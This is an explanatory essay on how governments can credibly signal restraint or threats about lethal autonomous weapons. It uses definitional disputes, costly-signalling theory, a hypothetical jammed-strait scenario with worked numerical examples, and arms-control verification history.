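# How governments can credibly signal their intentions on lethal autonomous weapons

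## Autonomous weapons, intentions and ambiguity

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, but they still disagree widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support.

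Even without a ban, a government can try to convince others of how it will behave. It may want a rival to believe that its drones will hold fire unless a person approves the shot, or that they will shoot back if the rival attacks. The statement or action it uses to do this is a signal. The government is the sender, and whoever must decide whether to believe it, abroad or at home, is the receiver. Every such signal faces two difficulties: outsiders can rarely see how autonomous a weapon is, and a government can undo most commitments quickly. A more basic problem is that sender and receiver often mean different things by "autonomous weapon".

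### Who selects the target

Many participants in the debate use the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an object, or a specific group of objects, for attack. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A crude weapon may therefore qualify even when a very advanced one does not.

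In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, but software may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot and steer the munition. Instead of picking each target individually, the operator may choose what the Department calls a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the Department counts it as autonomous. A remotely piloted drone is actively controlled by an operator elsewhere. People often say a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one, and "out of the loop" when the weapon works without further human involvement.

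One drone can move between these categories. The American company Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If a crew ran it that way with nobody watching, it would be an autonomous weapon. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person must decide whether to attack once the drone has found a potential target, which makes it semi-autonomous. If an operator steered and aimed it throughout, it would be a remotely piloted drone. The airframe and warhead could stay the same in every case, and only the software settings and the crew's orders would differ.

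Weapons that can switch between human and automatic control have existed for decades. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US warships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the sailor turns on an automatic mode and the gun fires at them by itself.

Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, recounts the dispute over it. In April 2024, journalists citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers reported that the military relied on such software on a large scale for target lists. By some accounts, officers approved a recommendation after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military called the journalists'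 figures baseless, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was an autonomous system. The letter of the US definition supports that denial because a person still selected the target, though twenty seconds may leave little time to assess one.

### One pledge, several meanings

How much a government gives up by pledging not to field autonomous weapons depends on how it defines them. Under the US definition, the pledge would cover a good deal, including supervised weapons and Israel's Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Another government may have a much narrower definition in mind. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, criticise one influential definition under which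 a weapon counts only if it expands its own capabilities beyond human expectations, with no human intervention. Thresholds of that kind leave out most weapons now in service or close to it, so a government that used this definition could field Harpies without breaking its pledge.

Others favor a broader definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues for treating targeting software as a weapon in its own right if it can choose what to strike and direct the drones that do it. Under that definition, a government could have an autonomous weapon running on a server at headquarters even if none of its drones selected their own targets.

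Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics find even the US definition too broad because it might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The Department has addressed both, though hardly in a way that would satisfy a suspicious foreign observer. It exempts mines, and it treats a homing missile as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the operator's chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile's classification therefore depends partly on how the crew launches it.

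Even a shared definition does not settle every case. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt them down one at a time, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

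Analysts disagree even about how autonomous weapons already in combat are. Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U drone autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, right after stating that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy.

### Judgment, oversight and control

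Many governments avoid the argument over categories and instead promise that people will keep some part in decisions about force. These promises sound alike. The table shows the US wording beside the British and NATO wordings, as The Cove quotes them.

| Sender | Wording | Document | What it appears to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons whose design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment |
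| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight"; in wider policy, "meaningful human control" | Joint Service Publication 936 (2024); *Ambitious, safe, responsible* | Supervision, in a form that varies with context |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply" | Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence (2021, revised 2024) | Care in using military AI of any kind, and a person who answers for it |

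The word "appropriate" is important here, and its meaning is flexible, as the US government has openly acknowledged. In a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government explained that no single level of human judgment suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, stresses that he and his colleagues deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". The American standard calls for an informed human decision before the use of force, but that decision can come long before. In one of his examples, a commander authorises an attack and an operator launches a missile into an area where communications do not work. The missile's software then searches for a target, and nobody can call it off. Under the American standard,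 both people have exercised judgment, even though the missile had not found a target when they acted.

A receiver who had understood this as a promise of human control would feel cheated. Horowitz writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. British policy uses the phrase, and 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement to the CCW's expert group in September 2025. Horowitz also recalls a senior US Air Force official who spoke of the service's commitment to "meaningful human control", despite the US government's opposition to the phrase.

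The Cove treats the US, British and NATO formulas as closely related because all three rest on the same law of war, with its duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm proportionate. That may be enough for a lawyer, but a rival who wants to know whether a drone will fire once its radio link is down would draw very different conclusions from "control" and "judgment". The date of the text also matters, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

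### What a government might promise or threaten

The broadest promise is not to develop autonomous weapons at all, but it is ambiguous because development has no obvious starting point. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, but as Horowitz points out, it does not cover research, prototypes or experiments. A government that drew the same line could build and test a working prototype and deny that it had begun formal development. It could also promise only not to field such weapons, meaning not to give them to units for operations, and keep a finished design in reserve.

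A government that promises not to use force without human approval can still build and field any weapons it likes. The promise restricts only the mode in which crews operate a drone such as the Altius, and outsiders can rarely check that mode. The United States has made this kind of promise about nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them.

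A government can also limit autonomy to certain places or targets, and soldiers have practical reasons to want this. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his service with a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. Horowitz has a similar rule of thumb about "cleaner" battlefields, and thinks it is easier to show that such weapons can hit ships and planes accurately than to show that they can judge whether a person is a lawful target. A state might therefore allow autonomous attacks only against missiles, aircraft and warships, and not against people.

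All of these are assurances, in which the sender promises to hold back. A government may also want to make a threat, such as a warning that it will use autonomous weapons if an enemy attacks first. Some statements work as both. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A competitor could take this as an offer of mutual restraint, a warning, or an excuse prepared in advance.

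Threats and assurances can undermine each other. CSIS observes that most of today's drones become useless or drift off course once an enemy cuts the link to their operator. The more firmly a government insists that its drones never fire without human approval, the less a rival with good jamming equipment has to fear from them. If the government hints at autonomous retaliation to restore deterrence, it will worry the people it meant to reassure.

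Those people include the rival, the sender's own legislature and voters, and allies who may have to use its equipment. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a strike recommended by a partner's software and is unsure whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. Countries that host foreign forces also listen. Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about the directive that an incident could lead other governments to restrict or revoke US access to bases and airspace. A public statement reaches all of these receivers at once, and the sender cannot choose which of them takes it most seriously.

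### Where ambiguity comes from

An operating environment is ambiguous when observers cannot tell, in the time they have, what a weapon did, in which mode, or on whose orders.

Jammed communications are an obvious source of ambiguity. A drone that loses its link is close to useless unless it can carry on alone, so every military has a reason to let its drones do so. Jamming also prevents the owner from seeing what the drone is doing or calling it back. The other side sees the drone keep coming but cannot know whether its software is choosing targets or finishing a task an operator set earlier.

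Civilians near the target add another kind of doubt. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He also shows that a person on the spot can still misidentify a target. In August 2009, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one place, and he authorised his men to fire on it. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. An observer who learns that a strike hit the wrong people therefore cannot infer that a machine selected them.

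It may also be unclear whose weapon it was, because a drone carries no crew to capture or question and several forces may operate similar models in the same area. Even when the owner is known, the software setting may not be. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as its mission requires.

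The hardest question to resolve is whether anyone ordered what the weapon did. The Department of Defense's list of possible causes of a weapon's failure includes human error, coding mistakes, lost communications, cyber-attack, jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals). Simmons-Edler and colleagues add a case in which an autonomous patrol on a tense border classifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire. Gallego fears a worse case, in which an adversary manipulates hastily fielded American systems to cause an incident. Because all of these things can happen, a government that did order an attack can always blame the software.

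### Two navies in a jammed strait

In a hypothetical case that combines these doubts, rival states on the north and south shores of a narrow strait both patrol it with armed drone boats. Tankers and fishing boats pass through all day, which makes the strait a harder place to use autonomous weapons than the emptier open ocean. Each navy's boats can run either autonomously or semi-autonomously, in which case an operator ashore selects every target. The northern government has pledged in public that its boats will not fire without human approval. The southern government has warned that it will answer any attack on its vessels, with autonomous weapons if necessary.

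One night, heavy jamming in the strait cuts both navies off from their boats, and neither knows who is responsible. When the links return, a northern boat has fired its weapon, a southern boat is sinking, and a nearby fishing boat is on fire.

Southern commanders can think of at least four explanations. A northern operator may have approved the shot just before the link failed. The northern navy may have switched its boats to autonomous mode. The northern boat's software may have classified a sharp turn by the southern boat as the start of an attack. Or a third party may have fed the northern boat false signals to start a fight. Depending on the explanation, the right response might be anything from a telephone call to retaliation, and the southern commanders have a few minutes to choose. Northern commanders may not know what happened either, because they had lost sight of the boat.

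The northern pledge does not settle the matter because "approval" can mean different things. If the northern government meant it in the loose American sense of judgment, the commander gave that approval by authorising the patrol and setting the rules for firing, and an autonomous shot does not break the pledge. The southern government took the pledge to mean that a person would approve each target. It had also warned that it would answer any attack, and must now decide whether this was one.

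## What makes a signal believable

Long before the jamming, the southern government in the hypothetical strait had to decide how far to trust the northern pledge. Suppose the northern government had clarified it by promising that an operator ashore would approve every target. That promise could have come from a restrained government, which would keep human approval even in a crisis, or from an opportunistic one, which would drop it once autonomous boats offered an advantage. Signalling theorists call a sender's true preferences, which the receiver cannot observe, its type.

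Both types can say the same things, and statements that carry no penalty, whether true or false, are called cheap talk. Cheap talk can help governments that want the same outcome. But an opportunist wants its rival's trust at least as badly as a restrained government does, and will say whatever it takes to get it. The southern government therefore needs a signal that an opportunist would be less willing to send, or a promise that an opportunist would lose too much by breaking. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that such a signal must leave a dishonest sender worse off, though not necessarily an honest one. Even an expensive gesture is weak evidence of restraint if an opportunist would willingly make it too.

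### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on a related problem in the 1950s. The United States was threatening nuclear war to protect its allies, but carrying out the threat would have been suicidal, so its enemies had reason to doubt it. Schelling argued, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, that a government can make such a commitment more believable by making it impossible, or far too damaging, to back out.

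*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They tie their hands when they create audience costs, the political penalties they will suffer if they break a public commitment. They sink costs when they spend money they cannot recover whatever they do next, for example by mobilising troops. Tying hands changes leaders' later incentives, because breaking their word would now bring political penalties. A pure sunk cost leaves those incentives unchanged, and it is informative only if some types of leader would have been unwilling to incur it.

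In Fearon's game models of the two methods, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. That is, they never signal by either method and then fail to respond to a challenge. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which the models do not explain. This may be partly because most real signals mix the two methods. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chances of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. Bluffing became possible when *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) included both effects in one model.

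Reiter doubts that governments tie their hands much. He thinks leaders fear that a binding commitment will drag them into the wrong war, so they make commitments flexible enough to leave a way out. His evidence comes mainly from Cold War commitments to fight, which are more dangerous for a government than a promise to keep people in control of drones. But a navy that expects jamming would also value a way out, and the word "appropriate" in the American, British and NATO standards provides one.

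### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does afterwards, while tied hands impose costs later and only if the sender breaks its word. That leaves two other combinations, which earlier researchers had not distinguished.

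An instalment cost falls due later, often repeatedly, whatever the sender does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at roughly $260 million a year. Receivers have reason to discount instalment costs because they lie in the future and the sender may stop paying them. A government that relies on them may therefore also have to tie its hands, so that it faces a penalty if it stops paying.

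A reducible cost is one that the sender incurs immediately but partly recovers if it acts as it signalled. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters cost money straight away, but they save lives if war comes. A government that plans to back down gets no such benefit. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had received orders to prepare for casualties. This was among the reports that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

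Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their first case study covers signals about military AI and autonomy. The table lists some of their general AI examples beside Quek's military ones.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from Quek | Examples from CSET |
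|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | President Kennedy's public announcement of the blockade of Cuba | Policy statements, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Building a nuclear base abroad | Large investments in test facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | Running the base | Continuing verification of AI systems |
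| Reducible cost | At once | The sender recovers part by acting as it signalled | Bomb shelters for civilians | AI models whose workings are easier to interpret |

One policy can involve several of these costs. If the northern navy keeps an operator for every boat, it pays for the control rooms up front and the operators' wages every year. If the government has also publicly promised to do this, it risks an audience cost. Quek recommends assessing each type of cost separately, because a signal that carries little of one may carry a lot of another.

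The scheme helps sort costs, but it does not show whether an opportunist would accept them. A test range is expensive, but a government that plans to let its drones choose their own targets needs one at least as much as a government that does not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point in discussing how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One possible signal is to fund research that makes AI systems follow their written specifications, but developers and governments want such systems anyway, so the spending alone is weak evidence of restraint.

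### When a pledge stops an opportunist

A small model shows how large a penalty has to be. Its numbers are illustrative and have no unit. Suppose that an opportunist in the north would gain 10 by secretly dropping human approval, because its boats would react faster and keep fighting through jamming. If others find out, it pays a penalty, which might include lost votes at home, sanctions and the anger of allies. The pledge deters the opportunist only if:

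**probability of detection × penalty > 10**

| Probability of detection | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 10 |
| 50% | more than 20 |
| 25% | more than 40 |
| 10% | more than 100 |

If a violation brings a gain of 10, a penalty of 20 deters it only if the chance of detection is above 50%. If outsiders would notice only one violation in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Patell and Guest analyse the simpler case in which a violation always brings the penalty, so the penalty only has to match the gain. The chance of detection matters much more with autonomous weapons, since the violation may be a changed software setting.

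Penalties from different sources add up. If voters impose a penalty of 8, allies 7 and trading partners 10, the total is 25, and the pledge holds as long as the chance of detection is above 40%. Patell and Guest likewise expect that several measures together might reassure a worried rival, though no single one would.

When the penalty is large enough, an opportunist makes the pledge and keeps it, just as a restrained government would. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. The southern government still cannot tell which type it faces, but it does not need to, because both behave the same way. In Patell and Guest's basic model, tying hands never separates the types, because an aggressive government that refused to pledge would face a preventive attack. It always does better to pledge and decide later whether to cheat. The types separate only under the added assumption that an aggressive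 government would rather fight at once than leave its future advantage unused.

The penalty need not depend on voters, who may not care that their leaders deceived a rival. Patell and Guest suggest a form of reducible cost in which the sender deposits valuable assets with a third party and loses them if it breaks its commitment. It is hard to decide when to return the deposit, because an opportunist can behave well until it gets its assets back and then cheat. One answer is to deposit something the sender can keep using, such as computer chips that are held in another country and used remotely. Someone still has to discover the violation before seizing the chips. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the deposit must be worth more than 20, like any other penalty.

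A government can also reduce the gain from cheating. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes the feared action very difficult or impossible, such as building a limit into a weapon that stops it from operating outside a certain area. They think governments could agree on this more easily than on a limit that lets a weapon fire only after an enemy attack, because the weapon would only need to detect its location, not determine who started a war. If the northern boats could not fire autonomously in the strait, the north would gain nothing there by cheating, so no penalty would be needed. The southern government would still have to believe that the limit was real and that the north had no unrestricted boats elsewhere.

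### What the pledge itself reveals

Even when the penalty is too small to stop every opportunist, the southern government may learn something from the pledge if restrained governments make such pledges more often than opportunists do.

Imagine 100 governments in the northern position, 50 of them restrained and 50 opportunists. Before any pledge, the southern government sees a 50% chance that the northern government is restrained. Restrained governments pledge 90% of the time, and the few that refuse may dislike giving up flexibility. Opportunists pledge 60% of the time, and those that refuse may fear getting caught. So 45 restrained governments and 30 opportunists pledge. Since 45 of those 75 are restrained, a pledge raises the southern government's estimate from 50% to only 60%.

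A refusal to pledge would have revealed more. Only 5 restrained governments refuse, compared with 20 opportunists, so a refusal lowers the southern government's belief in restraint to 20%. Once most governments of both types have pledged, making the same pledge builds little trust, but refusing raises considerable suspicion. For a pledge to raise the southern government's belief to 90%, it would have to be so unattractive to opportunists that only 10% of them made it.

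The starting point also matters. If the southern government begins with a belief of only 20%, the same pledge raises it to about 27%.

Whether 60% is enough depends on how much the southern government would lose by trusting wrongly. Suppose protection, perhaps more escorts and better jammers, costs 8, and the south would lose 24 if it went without protection and an opportunist broke its pledge. A 40% chance of losing 24 is an average loss of 9.6, which is more than the 8 it would spend on protection. The south should go without protection only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the north is restrained. At 60%, it still builds the escorts, even though the pledge has made it more trusting.

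### Why paying up front can fail to reassure

The northern government might try to make its signal more believable by sinking costs, for instance by paying for an expensive public programme to train human operators. Whether this helps depends on how much each type of government values the trust it would gain.

Suppose that being believed is worth 6 to a restrained government, because the southern navy relaxes and the risk of war falls. It is worth 16 to an opportunist, which gets the same 6 plus another 10 from dropping human approval and taking advantage of a rival that is off its guard.

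No price now deters the opportunist without also deterring the restrained government. If the programme costs less than 6, both will pay for it, and the southern government learns nothing. If it costs more than 16, neither will. Between 6 and 16, only the opportunist will pay, so the payment should make the southern government more suspicious.

Patell and Guest prove a general version of this. In their model, a restrained government will accept signalling costs up to the cost of the war it hopes to avoid, while an aggressive one will accept that much plus whatever it would gain from exploiting the other side later. The same holds for instalment costs, which also fall on both types of government whatever they do.

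The result reverses when the restrained government has more to gain from being believed than the opportunist does. For example, both navies might save money for many years by keeping fewer boats at sea. A restrained government expects to enjoy the whole saving, worth 16, while an opportunist expects to break the arrangement within months and values it at only 6. Only the restrained government will then pay for a programme that costs 10, so paying for it distinguishes the two. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, similarly concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

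Scholars have long disagreed about how often governments can meet this condition. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the debate, offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even peaceful ones end up competing. Their opponents argue that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed but not too much to risk. No such gesture exists in the first set of numbers above, while any sacrifice between 6 and 16 works in the second. For autonomous weapons, much depends on how valuable a surprise would be compared with years of cheaper and calmer patrols. A government that expects one decisive battle has more reason to fake restraint than one that expects decades of routine encounters.

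### Why threats are easier to believe

Honest senders usually have an advantage when they make threats. If the southern government means to answer an attack, armed boats will help it fight, and their usefulness in any fight offsets part of their cost. A bluffing government that plans to back down gets much less from the same boats. Yoder argues that signals that favor honest senders are common in threats and much rarer in assurances.

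Assurances often hurt the honest sender too. If the northern navy really waits for human approval, it may be weaker against a third country with good jammers. A restrained government may therefore hesitate to bind itself tightly and settle for a mild assurance that an opportunist can easily copy. Domestic politics adds to the problem, because voters may punish a leader more readily for backing down from a threat than for breaking a promise of restraint to a rival.

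The sender's motives are also harder to read. Suppose the northern navy fits its boats with an autonomous mode and says it fears jamming by a different neighbour. That may be true, but an opportunist would say the same. Yoder points out that a state trying to reassure others has an incentive to blame its worrying behaviour on an issue those others care little about. A state making a threat usually wants to be clear about which issue it will fight over, because it hopes for a concession there.

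Autonomous weapons offer governments a new way to tie their own hands. Sacks (2023), a US Marine Corps reserve captain, suggests in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that a government could show its resolve by openly switching its weapons to autonomous mode. For example, a navy could blockade an area with unmanned vessels that attack any foreign craft within a set distance. An approaching enemy could no longer hope that the commander would lose his nerve, because the commander would no longer decide whether to attack.

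Sacks finds this most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the enemy knows that they will. If the navy has never tested them properly, its threat is a bluff, even if the enemy believes it. If they work but the enemy does not know it, the enemy may sail into them by mistake. A navy that can switch the autonomous mode on can probably also switch it off, and Reiter's argument suggests that leaders would want to keep that option. An enemy that suspects a hidden override has less to fear. The threat also depends on the enemy knowing which mode the vessels are in, so it has the same observation problem as the northern pledge.

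### When the sender changes

So far we have assumed that the northern government's preferences stay the same. In practice, leaders leave office, and those who remain may change their minds. Such a change in preferences is called a type shift, and it can undo even a sincere promise.

If the northern policy of human approval has a 15% chance of reversal each year, its chance of surviving four years is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. Even if the southern government were certain that the present northern leaders are restrained, it would still face almost even odds that their policy will be gone in four years.

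This assumes that every year is equally risky. If the risk is 2% in each of three quiet years and 45% in an election year, the policy also has about a 52% chance of surviving all four. The southern government could then wait for the election before making expensive decisions. In the United States, the new yearly review of Directive 3000.09 creates a regular opportunity to change the policy, though a review can also leave it unchanged.

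Patell and Guest work out how much risk of a type shift a receiver can accept. If *p* is the chance that a restrained sender turns aggressive, *c* the cost of acting against it now, and *V* the loss if it later exploits the receiver's trust, the receiver should hold back only if:

**p ≤ c / V**

In the strait, the southern government loses 8 if it protects itself and 24 if it trusts wrongly, so it can accept a risk of up to one-third. With a 15% yearly chance of reversal, the total risk is about 28% after two years and 39% after three. The southern navy can therefore wait for now if it could build its defences in two years, but it should start today if it would need three, even if the northern leaders are sincere.

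That calculation is pessimistic because it counts every reversal as the start of an attack. A new northern government might announce that it was dropping the policy but never attack. The announcement would also give the southern government some warning, whereas a secret change to the boats' software would give none.

Tying hands works less well over long periods. Fearon, quoted by Yoder, argued that leaders and circumstances change, so a long-term commitment is tied less directly to the leader who made it than one made in a crisis. Patell and Guest see some value in regular diplomatic contact, which lets a government renew its assurances and gives others a chance to notice that its aims are changing.

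A power shift creates a different difficulty, because the northern government may gain much more from acting on the same preferences. Suppose it has a handful of autonomous boats today and will have several hundred in five years, and that an opportunist's gain from dropping human approval rises from 10 to 50. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter it rises from more than 20 to more than 100. The old penalty of 20 would no longer deter an opportunist even if detection were certain. The penalty may also shrink as the gain grows, because a more powerful state has less to fear from others' disapproval.

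An opportunistic state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well for the time being. Yoder uses China in the early 2000s as an example. It cooperated with American-led institutions, but a China with hostile aims would have done the same to avoid opposition while its economy grew. American observers could not tell whether its aims were hostile, and the United States hedged. Threats, by contrast, become easier to believe when a state's power is growing, because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing once it is stronger.

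Patell and Guest analysed both problems for a much more extreme case than armed drones, in which AI might let the United States permanently overpower every rival. Other countries could then hardly punish it for breaking a promise. Even in that case, Patell and Guest think assurances could help if rivals doubted that such an advantage was possible or that the United States would want to abuse it. The gains from autonomous weapons may be far smaller. A country whose navy wins control of a strait still needs trading partners and allies and has to worry about how its neighbours will respond, so ordinary penalties remain largely effective.

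But detection is likely to be harder. The whole world would notice if one country used AI to overpower another, whereas a navy might change the firing mode of its boats without outsiders finding out. In the simple model, a violation worth 10 that outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of detecting requires a penalty of more than 100, the same as a violation worth 100 that is certain to be detected.

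## Why outsiders can rarely verify how autonomous a weapon is

A penalty for breaking a pledge deters nobody if outsiders never notice the breach. For most weapons, outsiders verify that a government is keeping a commitment by counting, photographing and inspecting objects. Human approval, which the northern government has promised, is much harder to check in these ways.

### What a rival can see

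The southern government can use satellites and spies to count the northern fleet's boats in harbour without anyone's permission. It can also easily tell that they are uncrewed, because most such craft have no room for people, as the physicists Gubrud and Altmann point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They also doubt that a government could hide a large programme to develop autonomous weapons, since powerful ones would need extensive testing in autonomous mode. But someone watching such a test from a distance may not be able to tell whether an operator is taking part.

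Antennas on the southern shore can pick up radio traffic between the boats and their base. This traffic shows that a boat is in contact with something ashore, but if the navy encrypts it, outsiders cannot tell whether a person is choosing the targets. A silent boat may be running by itself or waiting for orders. Radio silence does not rule out remote control either, because some remotely piloted weapons receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable, as Harack, Trager and colleagues mention in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

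Wreckage is more informative. The southern navy might recover cameras, processors and perhaps some readable software from a sunken boat, and conclude that the boat could choose its own targets. But the navy would not know whether it had done so on the night it fired unless a log survived.

Even specialists have to hedge about how autonomous a weapon is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used public information to compile a table of 26 AI-enabled military systems, with each one's developer, purpose and stage of deployment. But they can say only that Russia's Lancet drone, which has been widely used in Ukraine, "reportedly" has autonomous targeting, and that an Estonian ground robot "potentially" does.

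This uncertainty weakens assurances more than threats. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but that proving it lacks one is much harder. The southern government could show that its boats can attack without human control by inviting foreign observers to a test range, jamming every radio link and letting the boats sink a row of targets. The northern government has no comparable way to show that its boats cannot do this.

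### Why missiles are easier to count

Arms control has worked best for objects that are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their biggest warships without inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 paper in which the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so rivals would have had time to notice and respond. The same powers failed to limit military aircraft, partly because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers.

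Satellites later made missiles in fixed silos almost as easy to count as battleships. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the American-Soviet SALT I talks succeeded after similar negotiations in 1964 had failed.

Counting weapons is also difficult, because mobile missiles can move at night and some information is available only while the other side chooses to share it. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Early international safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons focused on facilities that governments had declared. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although every weapons programme involved ended or became known before it produced a bomb.

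Somebody still has to build, move and store a hidden missile, but Gubrud and Altmann thought that making a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous might take only a software switch. Diplomats in the 1930s worried that airliners might be turned into bombers within weeks. An armed drone could become autonomous in seconds, and its operator could switch it back before an inspector arrived.

### Inspections and military secrets

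The southern government could ask to look inside the boats. Coe and Vaynman explain why such requests often fail. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating too risky, but the more they see, the more they learn that would help their own side in a war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if:

**least transparency that deters cheating ≤ most transparency that is safe for the inspected state**

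If an opportunistic northern government would gain 10 by cheating and lose 20 if caught, as before, inspections must catch more than half of all violations to deter it. If any inspection that catches more than 30% would also reveal how to defeat the boats' sensors, no arrangement would suit both governments. A better-designed inspection might catch 60% without revealing this, which would make an agreement possible.

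American and Soviet negotiators found such a design in the 1980s, while discussing a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself, because they would have given Soviet inspectors access to its stealth technology and factories. The treaty signed in 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At one production plant, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

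The trade-off also makes it hard to interpret a refusal to allow inspections. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the security office that guarded him, while the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. Similarly, a navy that keeps foreigners away from its drones may be hiding an autonomous mode, or it may only be hiding the weaknesses of its cameras.

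Coe and Vaynman's evidence is historical and doesn't cover software, but software fits the conditions that they think make the trade-off severe. A banned capability is hard to monitor if it is small, quick to produce, easy to keep at many sites and similar to something legal. Inspections are especially dangerous if other secrets are kept nearby. An inspector who read a drone's targeting code to look for a forbidden mode might also learn which decoys would fool the drone.

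Software is harder to monitor than anything in their model, for two reasons. First, complete access to a drone today does not show what software it will run tomorrow, even though they assume that a state can always make cheating visible by granting enough access. Second, a government that has promised restraint would rather keep its autonomous mode secret until it needs it, whereas they assume that a successful arms build-up soon becomes obvious because the state wants to bargain with its new strength.

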